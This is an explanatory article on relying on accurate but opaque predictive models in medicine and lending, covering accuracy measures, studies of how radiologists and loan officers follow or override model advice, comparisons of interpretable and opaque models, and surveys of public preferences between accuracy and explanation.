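# Relying on accurate but unexplained AI in medicine and finance

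## Opaque models, explanations and how reliance is measured

An opaque model, or black box, is a predictive model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Hospitals use such models to estimate whether a scan shows cancer, and lenders use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay. The usual argument for relying on them is that they are more accurate than the alternatives, although researchers dispute how often that is true. People who accept this argument give up knowing the reasons for a decision in return for fewer mistakes. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends as much on how people use the output as on the model.

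A radiologist may read a screening mammogram with a risk score beside it. In the Singapore study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, researchers used software to score each view of each breast from 0% to 100%, and took the highest as the patient's score. If that score is 72%, with no reasons given, and the radiologist finds nothing suspicious in the images, the radiologist must either recall a woman who looks healthy or dismiss the score.

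A loan officer can face the same problem. The file shows a shop owner's income, credit history, requested amount and a 30% predicted chance of default, but the officer has visited the shop and thinks the business is sound. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) studies loan officers in roughly this position, at a company where an AI model recommends and the officer decides.

### Opacity, complexity and secrecy

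A model can be opaque without being complicated, though people often treat the two words as synonyms. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses the term "black box" for any function that is too complicated for humans to comprehend or that a company keeps secret. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the practical consequences differ. Outsiders at least know which variables a complicated but public model uses and can probe its parts, whereas they may be unable to query a secret model at all, however simple it is. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She cites evidence that COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, not because it is complicated.

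A complex model is not always opaque. Rudin describes a lending model with many alternative conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. Nobody could keep hundreds of them in mind, but if an applicant is refused because of a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue accounts, the lender can give that one condition as a complete and true reason. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, identifies technical illiteracy as another source of opacity. A model that a bank's analysts can read line by line may still be opaque to a loan officer. Opacity therefore depends on the user as well as the model, and a bank can sometimes remove it through disclosure or training without changing the model.

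An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to trace how each input affects the output. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) give decision trees and linear regression as examples in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. This explanation may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the prediction (such as how much of a predicted default risk comes from low income and how much from a short credit history), or a written rationale, which is a plain-language justification that a language model writes.

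With an interpretable model, the reasons shown to the user are the model's actual calculation, whereas a post-hoc explanation approximates that calculation and can reach the same answers in a different way. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, so if the model is still needed, its explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can mislead, and they also prefer a simple model where one is good enough. They still defend explanations, partly because a clinician who sees that a model gave a worrying lab result little or no weight has a reason to distrust it for that patient.

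### Measures of accuracy

"More accurate" can mean several things, as the following example shows. Suppose a model gives each of ten patients a probability of having cancer. Four have the disease, and their scores are 90%, 70%, 60% and 30%. The six healthy patients score 50%, 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

The hospital needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. If doctors investigate everyone who scores 45% or above, they catch three of the four cancers, so sensitivity, the share of true cases that the test flags, is 75%. They also correctly leave out five of the six healthy patients, so specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears, is 83%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raises sensitivity to 100% and reduces specificity to 67%. Because the same model produces both results, a sensitivity figure means little without the matching specificity.

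The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold. Four sick and six healthy patients make 24 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher score in 22 of them. In the other two, the sick patient at 30% is paired with the healthy patients at 50% and 40%. The AUC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant.

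Doctors and lenders also read a score as a probability, so accuracy depends on calibration as well as ranking. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcome occurs. The model passes the crudest check, since its ten scores average 40% and 40% of the patients have cancer. A stricter check would take many patients who score near 30% and see whether about 30% of them are ill. Halving every score would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the average prediction would be 20% for a group in which 40% are ill, and a doctor who used the old threshold would miss three of the four cancers.

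Some scores are not probabilities. The commercial system in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* grades exams from 1 to 10, and its developers set the scale so that about a tenth of exams fall into each grade. In a population where about six women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, about 100 of those 1,000 would get a 10, and about 94 of them would be healthy even if all six cancers were in that group. A radiologist would therefore be wrong to read a 10 as near-certain cancer.

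### Trust and reliance

A person relies on a model when its output changes or settles their decision, whether or not they say they trust it. Deference is a stronger form of reliance, in which the person adopts the model's answer in place of their own judgement. A loan officer who approves a smaller loan because of a poor score has relied on the model without deferring to it.

Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong and one could have done better, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is the habit of accepting automated output without enough checking, which can cause over-reliance errors. A doctor who never checks may still do no harm on a day when the model is always right.

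Trust questionnaires are a poor measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and stress that trust is an attitude while reliance is behaviour. People may have to use a system they distrust, or may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them. To observe reliance, most researchers use a judge-advisor set-up, in which the participant answers, sees the advice, and may then revise the answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments followed this order. The initial answer matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, researchers cannot infer reliance from a case in which the person and the model agreed from the start.

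Even with such data, the measured rate of over-reliance depends heavily on which cases are counted. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates 1,548 decisions by radiologists who classified knee MRI scans, first alone and then with a simulated AI system. In 1,041 of them, the radiologist's first answer already matched the advice. The advice was wrong in 306 cases, and the radiologist's final answer was wrong in 103 of those. That suggests an over-reliance rate of 34%, but in 82 of the 103 cases the radiologist had been wrong before seeing the advice. The rate is 9% (21 of 223) if we count only the cases in which the radiologist was right at first and the advice was wrong.

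Under-reliance changes in the opposite direction, rising when the count takes the starting answer into account. The radiologists gave a wrong final answer in 20% of all cases with correct advice. In the 284 of those cases where they had started wrong, they stayed wrong in 238, or 84%. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that use the looser way of counting and ten that take the starting answer into account, so "over-reliance" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

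Rates also vary widely with the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed only 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right.

### The override identity

An override is a final decision that differs from the model's recommendation. Overrides are the only route by which a person can make the result better or worse than the model alone, and a short piece of algebra shows by how much. Let *v* be the share of cases that the person overrides. Within those cases, let *a* be the chance that the final answer is right and *m* the chance that the model was right. In all other cases the final answer is the model's answer, so both are right equally often; call that chance *c*. Then:

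- team accuracy = (1 − *v*) × *c* + *v* × *a*
- model accuracy = (1 − *v*) × *c* + *v* × *m*
- team accuracy − model accuracy = *v* × (*a* − *m*)

The term for the untouched cases cancels, leaving the share of cases the person overrides times the person's advantage over the model in those cases. Neither the person's average skill nor the model's appears in the formula.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases in which a reader must choose among several diagnoses. Reader A overrides it 60 times, correcting 25 errors and replacing 35 right answers with wrong ones. This changes accuracy by 0.06 × (25/60 − 35/60), or minus one percentage point, so the reader and model together get 890 cases right. Reader B overrides it 30 times, correcting 20 errors, replacing 5 right answers with wrong ones, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another in the other 5 cases. This changes accuracy by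 0.03 × (20/30 − 5/30), or plus 1.5 points, so the reader and model together get 915 cases right.

Sixty random overrides would have hit about 6 of the model's errors. Reader A's 60 overrides hit 25 and corrected all of them, compared with 20 corrected by Reader B. The losses come from Reader A's other 35 overrides, which replaced correct answers. When a model is right nine times in ten, a person can be four times better than chance at spotting its mistakes and still lower overall accuracy.

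When only two answers are possible, every override turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so overriding helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Campagner and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the pair to beat both the person alone and the model alone, provided that the model is more accurate than the person and the person never departs from an answer on which both agree. They tested this on seven clinical datasets, and the pair beat both members in three. The table shows two of the seven datasets alongside the invented readers.

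| | Cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Model alone | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A (invented) | 1,000 | 25 | 35 | 90% | 89% |
| Reader B (invented) | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 90% | 91.5% |
| Knee MRI, simulated AI | 1,548 | 203 | 249 | 80% | 77% |
| Colorectal endoscopy, real AI | 10,580 | 1,199 | 424 | 73% | 80% |

The knee radiologists scored 76% on their own, so the advice helped them slightly, but the simulated system alone would have given the hospital more right answers. The endoscopists scored 77% alone and worked with a weaker model, and the combination did better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong model keeps people from correcting it. Their own counts fit a different explanation better, because in all four datasets where the pair failed to beat the model, clinicians kept a wrong first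 answer against correct advice far more often than they gave up a right one. The procedure may have contributed, because people who have just committed to an answer may be slow to drop it.

### Errors of unequal harm

The identity counts every error equally, but some errors matter more than others to patients and lenders. A false alarm on a mammogram leads to further tests and some anxious weeks, while a missed cancer can be fatal. Van Calster and colleagues show how a decision threshold expresses this difference. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment at probability *p* is worthwhile when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *H*, so the break-even threshold *t* satisfies *t*/(1 − *t*) = *H*/*B*. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery on ovarian tumours, which implies that they accept up to nine unnecessary operations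 for each cancer they treat and value the benefit at nine times the harm. The weights are a matter of judgement, and clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

A missed cancer counts here as nine units of harm, a false alarm as one, and the five swaps between wrong diagnoses as neutral. If the 25 errors that Reader A corrected were missed cancers and the 35 spoiled answers were false alarms, Reader A prevented 225 units of harm and caused 35, despite lowering accuracy. If Reader B's 20 corrections removed false alarms and the 5 spoiled answers were missed cancers, Reader B prevented 20 units and caused 45, despite raising accuracy. For this reason Van Calster and colleagues object to using statistical measures alone to decide whether a model belongs in practice, and they deny that any AUC value shows that a model is useful.

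Experiments often penalize different errors equally, even when one would do more harm in practice. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants played bank loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw a model's prediction of repayment and could then revise their rating. They lost ten cents for confidently approving a loan that defaulted and the same amount for confidently refusing a borrower who would have repaid. A real lender can lose most of the principal in a default but only the profit on the loan in a mistaken refusal.

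### What different study designs can show

Some researchers plant wrong advice on purpose and watch whether people follow it. This is an efficient way to measure susceptibility, since a good model might otherwise produce too few errors to study, but it does not measure the net effect of using the model. Suppose that planted errors lead people to abandon a right answer 40% of the time. If the real model errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, and people alone would have been right in 70 of those, they lose 28 right answers. If it errs in 10 cases, they lose about 3. This calculation also leaves out the gains from good advice. The rate of planted errors can also change the behaviour under study, because people who notice a system's early mistakes tend to give its advice less weight afterwards.

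To estimate a model's net effect, researchers mix right and wrong advice in the proportion the model would produce, and compare people with and without the model. The same data show whether people can tell good advice from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw a model's two leading candidate answers on 122 low-confidence questions. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference only slightly. Their accuracy rose significantly only on the questions that the model had answered correctly. Such results may not hold in clinics and banks, since of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated system.

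Field studies follow actual patients and loans. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women in the Swedish breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a sign of what the readers had missed, were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier safety analysis of 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

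This trial provides the strongest kind of evidence on whether a way of working does good. It is weaker evidence about reliance, because it compared whole procedures and its headline results do not separate the model's contribution from the radiologists' use of it. Outcome data from the field are also incomplete. A rejected loan applicant never gets the chance to default, so the bank cannot learn whether the refusal was a mistake. Chen and colleagues used the lender's records of loan profits to estimate what loan officers added beyond the model's recommendations.

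### Repeated exposure

A radiologist may respond to a score differently after a year than in the first week. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) split the total effect of assistance at a given moment into two parts. The immediate effect is the effect of receiving the tool for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it all along. If a tool raises accuracy by 3 points at first and habituation lowers it by 4, the total effect is a loss of 1 point, but a one-day experiment would show only the 3-point gain. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares the performance of people who have just lost the tool with that of people who never had it. A negative value means that using the tool has eroded people's own ability.

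Over time, users may check the model less, tire of false alarms and ignore correct ones (clinicians call this alert fatigue), or learn where the model fails. Common trial designs can lead researchers to misjudge all of these habits. Many researchers randomize case by case, so the same doctor uses the tool for some patients and not for others. A doctor who has the tool for half of the cases develops only part of the habit that constant use would produce.

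Wang and Baiocchi's formulas allow a rough calculation. If the model is right 90% of the time, and long, constant use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it whether it is right or wrong, then a long trial that provides the tool in half of the cases would understate the gain in accuracy by about 8 points. Agreeing indiscriminately with a model that is usually right raises average accuracy, even though it removes the person's ability to catch the remaining errors.

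Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance from 2023 to 2026, more than half of them in medicine. Three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions. Only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect of the assistance changed with exposure or persisted after it ended.

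## How much accuracy an opaque model adds

A logistic regression, the standard interpretable model in lending, multiplies each input by a weight that is the same for every borrower, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If a large loan is risky for a borrower on a low income and safe for one on a high income, the model will misjudge both unless an analyst adds a term for the combination of loan size and income. Forty variables form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, far more than an analyst could examine one by one. A complex model can pick up such interactions without the analyst's help. Boosted trees, the most common opaque models for tables of data, add up hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

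Complex models have a larger advantage on raw images and text. A mammogram contains millions of pixels, none of which means anything on its own. A neural network combines pixels into edges and edges into shapes, and training determines which shapes count as signs of cancer. To use a simple model, an analyst would first have to measure the shapes by hand.

In many tables, people have already summarized the raw records into useful variables. A bank that records "late payments in the past year" has condensed a long account history into one number, and more late payments nearly always mean more risk. A complex model can therefore find little in such data that a simpler one would miss.

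Between the two extremes are generalized additive models, which replace each fixed weight with a curve, so that risk can climb steeply with age after 70 and hardly at all before. Some versions also add a surface for selected pairs of variables:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Researchers usually class these models as interpretable because a person can plot every curve and surface. One widely used version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), fits the curves with boosted trees. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, ran EBMs on several public datasets, and the gain over a linear model differed greatly between two of them. In predictions of bicycle hire, the typical error was 142 for a linear model, 100 for an EBM without pairwise interactions and 49 for an EBM with them. Interactions matter a great deal there, plausibly because the morning rush happens only on working days. In predictions of diabetes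 from 21 health indicators for 70,692 people, the same three models had AUCs of 0.825, 0.829 and 0.831. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many variables at once dominate the data.

### The dispute over the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful variables, where she finds simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more accuracy by interpreting the results, which helped them find faults in the data and reprocess it, and their most accurate models were simple ones.

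Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use. It draws on more than 130 factors, yet in data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about complex models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and its opacity comes from secrecy, not complexity.

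There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. Researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose error on a dataset is within a small margin, say one percentage point, of the most accurate model's. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. When variables overlap, as income, education and occupation do, models can use different ones and predict almost equally well, so the set can be very large. The larger it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. But even a large set may contain only complicated models, and a simple one can be hard to find. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computation and expert time to build.

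Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen (2023) reject post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold" in *Algorithmic Explainability*, but they expect interpretable models to be less accurate in some cases, including in medicine. They want decision makers to face that loss openly. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* also describes a frequent trade-off between accuracy and explainability, particularly for neural networks. Neither position contradicts Rudin's, since she denies only that the trade-off is inevitable. Both differ from her on how often it occurs, which is a question for experiments.

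In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared opaque and interpretable models on school records, to predict which students would fail, and on house sales, to predict which homes would sell for $645,000 or more. In both cases the best models of each kind differed by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy. But tax assessors, the intended users of the housing model, could inspect only a quarter of homes. Among the quarter that each model ranked highest, 85% were expensive homes for the best opaque model and 78% for the best interpretable one. Assessors using the opaque model would therefore make 70 more visits to expensive homes in every 1,000. In the school data, the best models of each kind were equally accurate among the students they ranked highest.

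Bell and colleagues also asked 168 people in education and 168 in real estate to predict a model's output and name its most important variable. All participants saw a ranking of the variables by importance, whichever model they had. They did about equally well with opaque and interpretable models, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. They often picked the variable at the top of a decision tree diagram as the most important, even when it was not. These results challenge the assumption that a simple model is easy to understand, but they do not show that people understood the more accurate model. In the housing survey, the opaque model was a random forest that scored 78% on the top quarter, no better than the decision tree.

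### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for interpretable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

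Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one of them linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers showed this rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

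The researchers assumed that the neural network, too, treated asthma as protective. They could have corrected this, for instance by removing the asthma variable and retraining, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive prompt care and so appear to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC. That model also treated asthma as protective, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

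Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. A doctor could delete any of these terms or redraw its curve. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led the researchers to discover that the dataset recorded every heart rate in that range as zero.

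Testing for accuracy alone would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. Correcting the curve would probably have lowered the measured AUC while making the model safer to use.

### Comparisons on the same data

The table lists AUCs from studies that tested several models on the same data. The two medical rows are from 2015 and are now out of date, while the credit rows are from 2026.

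| Prediction | Logistic regression | Additive model with pairs | Opaque models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, mean of 14 datasets (Baesens and colleagues) | 0.715 | not tested | CatBoost 0.750; TabPFN-3 0.764 |
| Credit card default, Taiwan (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.719 | not tested | XGBoost 0.775 |
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.843 | 0.858 | boosted trees 0.849 |
| Hospital readmission within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.752 | 0.783 | boosted trees 0.784 |

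The first row comes from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which compared 33 methods. CatBoost is a form of boosted trees. TabPFN-3 is a newer kind of model that its developers train in advance on many other tables. A lender gives it past loans as examples, and it predicts the outcome of new ones without further training. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression by 0.049 on average, but it beat CatBoost by only 0.014. The statistical analysis gave a 43% probability that TabPFN-3 and CatBoost were practically equivalent, meaning within 0.01 of each other.

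TabPFN-3's lead depends on the amount of data. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. Baesens and colleagues also removed defaults from larger datasets until only 0.25% of borrowers had defaulted. CatBoost then fell to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression at 0.689, while TabPFN-3 stayed at 0.718. A bank with few recorded defaults might therefore gain nothing by replacing its logistic regression with boosted trees.

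Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, tried to combine accuracy with interpretability by adding a boosted-tree correction to a logistic regression. On data from 30,000 Taiwanese cardholders, this hybrid reached 0.776, a negligible 0.001 above boosted trees alone. It is only partly interpretable, because the logistic regression supplied at least 90% of the prediction, by the researchers' measure, in just 6.3% of test cases. In a second test, on East African data about who owns a bank account, the share of predictions that depended heavily on the opaque correction was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people. It may therefore be hardest to give clear reasons to the people for whom the correction matters most.

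*A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found a much larger gap in predicting bond defaults, with logistic regression scoring 0.637 and boosted trees 0.991. A single decision tree scored 0.937, so most of the gap came from the rigid form of logistic regression. Scores this close to 1 are unusual in default prediction and may mean that the task was easier than a real lender's.

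The most accurate opaque models for tabular data in general have changed quickly. In June 2025, tuned neural networks and boosted trees led *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark. By October 2026, pretrained models led *TabAbax* (2026), which ranks 41 methods on 142 datasets. The top model, Kumo-Tabular, beat other methods in 83% of comparisons, compared with 46% for tuned XGBoost and 22% for a tuned linear model. These percentages count narrow and large wins equally, and the 41 methods include no additive models.

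That omission matters, and Baesens and colleagues' comparison has it too. The gap between logistic regression and boosted trees shows how much accuracy flexibility adds. An additive model has much of that flexibility without being opaque, and in both of Caruana and colleagues' medical tasks it closed all or nearly all of the gap. The older results don't show whether it would do so against the pretrained models of 2026, in credit or on patient records. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable models on 79 classification datasets and found no consistent ranking, so a lender or hospital would also need to try more than one.

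Some interpretable models are also easier to interpret than others. Koike objects that an EBM's curves and surfaces can be too jagged for an expert to check against medical knowledge. His model uses only 15 smooth components. On the diabetes table it scored 0.824, about the same as logistic regression and 0.007 below the EBM with pairs.

For medical images, logistic regression on raw pixels is not a realistic alternative to deep learning. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she argues that designers can build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. A hospital's practical alternative is usually a radiologist working without the model. The MASAI trial, for example, found higher cancer detection with AI when compared against radiologists reading without it, not against an interpretable model.

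### What a small gain is worth to a lender

Even a 0.035 difference in AUC can be worth a lot to a lender. The AUCs in this example are Baesens and colleagues' averages, and the other inputs are assumed. Suppose 10,000 people each apply for a $10,000 loan, and 1,000 of them would default. The lender approves the 8,000 with the lowest predicted risk. Each default costs $6,000 after recoveries, and each repaid loan earns $800.

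Converting an AUC into a number of defaults also assumes that the risk scores of good and bad borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres is then √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This distance is 0.80 for logistic regression, 0.95 for CatBoost and 1.02 for TabPFN-3. The number of defaults then follows from setting the cut-off so that 8,000 applicants fall below it.

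| Model | AUC | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 556 | 7,444 | $2,619,200 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 505 | 7,495 | $2,966,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 483 | 7,517 | $3,115,600 |

Switching from logistic regression to CatBoost lets the lender avoid 51 defaults and lend to 51 more people who repay. This saves $306,000 in losses and earns another $40,800, raising profit by 13%. TabPFN-3 adds a further $149,600. Each 0.001 of AUC is worth roughly $10,000 here, so a gain of 0.035 would be worth pursuing, but a gain of 0.001 might not cover the cost of reviewing a more complicated model. Even with TabPFN-3, the lender turns away 1,483 people who would have repaid.

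These profits depend only on how well each model ranks applicants. A lender that also uses the probabilities to set interest rates or reserves needs them to be well calibrated, and logistic regression did better on this. Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. If the same error applied to the 8,000 approved loans, the lender would expect about 114 too few defaults and set aside about $680,000 too little. The lender can correct this by recalibrating the model on its own loans, but it has to check for the error first.

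### How an average score can mislead

A model can accurately predict something other than what its users need to know. The pneumonia model correctly predicted deaths among patients who received the usual care, but doctors deciding on admission needed to know the risk without that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the uncorrected model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to its customers. The model's AUC is therefore good evidence that it suits an insurer, but poor evidence that it suits doctors deciding whom to admit.

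The test set may also differ from the patients or borrowers the model will be used on. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. Such a cue can raise accuracy on test images from the same hospitals but fail where the equipment is different. Lenders have a similar problem because rejected applicants leave no repayment record, so a high AUC among past borrowers is weak evidence that the model is accurate for the kinds of applicants the bank used to refuse.

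Finally, a model can have a high overall AUC because it does well on easy cases. In most datasets, many of the pairs behind an AUC are easy to rank, such as a patient with an obvious tumour and one with a clear scan. Suppose that 80% of pairs are easy and 20% are hard. Model A ranks 97% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard ones correctly, for an overall AUC of 0.886. Model B ranks 93% and 65% correctly, for an AUC of 0.874. Model A has the higher AUC, but it is barely better than guessing on the pairs that doctors find difficult. One sepsis-treatment model did do worse in complex cases. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes a way to look for this problem by splitting the overall AUC into contributions from different groups of cases. A hospital that wants help with difficult scans should compare models on those scans, even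 if the resulting AUCs are much lower.

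## Why people accept answers they cannot inspect

Most people say they want to know how an AI system reaches its decisions, but many will give that up for accuracy, especially in medicine. Some people also turn down a free explanation because they would rather not know what it reveals, and professionals may follow a model to save time or avoid blame.

### What people say they would choose

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first study, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for an AI system to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organizing pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that made the decision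 themselves and systems that only advised a person.

A later study covered five uses of AI, including vaccine allocation and hiring, and varied the stakes and the scarcity of the resource. Participants rated an explanation as 0.85 points more important on the five-point scale when the stakes were high, and 0.49 points more important when the resource was scarce. In another study, participants rated the importance of an explanation for systems that were 60% to 90% accurate, and the average rating was at least 3.7 at every level of accuracy.

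Unlike the earlier questions, Studies 3B and 3C measured how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Participants moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". In Study 3B, 112 people judged every combination of stakes and scarcity for the five uses. In Study 3C, 1,344 people, who matched the US population in age, race and gender, each saw only one combination.

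On average, people preferred accuracy to an explanation, scoring −0.36 in Study 3B and −0.32 in Study 3C on a scale where 0 meant indifference and negative numbers favoured accuracy. High stakes moved answers further towards accuracy, by 0.42 in Study 3B and 0.28 in Study 3C, and scarcity moved them by 0.30 and 0.15. People were therefore most willing to give up an explanation in the situations where they valued it most. However, this pattern is very weak. In Study 3C, the effects of stakes and scarcity were 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations, and the effect of scarcity was no longer significant in a further experiment that did not mention that stakes and supply could vary.

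The overall preference for accuracy is also modest. The reported test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average answer was only a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 60% would favour accuracy and 40% an explanation.

Even this may overstate the preference for accuracy, because a fully explained system that is never right is useless. Nussberger and colleagues also told participants that a more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the value of accuracy. Hospitals and lenders usually face a less extreme trade-off. Replacing logistic regression with boosted trees raised the average AUC by 0.035 in Baesens and colleagues' credit data, and the slider studies don't show whether people would give up an explanation for a gain of that size.

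### Medicine compared with credit

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) studied two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear expert evidence before voting on a policy question. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. In each of four scenarios, the jurors chose between three automated systems. The first gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. The second matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which variables mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

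| Scenario | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. Yet in both medical scenarios, nearly all of them chose the system that gave no explanation.

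Jurors argued that an accurate stroke diagnosis saves lives, and that doctors do not normally explain how they reached one. In the kidney scenario, they worried about wasting an organ that could have helped someone else. One juror compared a match to winning the lottery, since the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came out.

In recruitment, accuracy seemed less important to the jurors because there may be no single best candidate, and a rejected applicant could use the reasons to do better next time. They were most critical of AI in the criminal justice scenario. Some doubted that any system could predict reoffending from such subjective data, and many wanted offenders to be able to discuss the decision and learn from it. The jurors seem to have valued an explanation mainly when someone could act on it. An applicant can get a missing qualification, but a patient can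 do little with the reasons for a kidney match.

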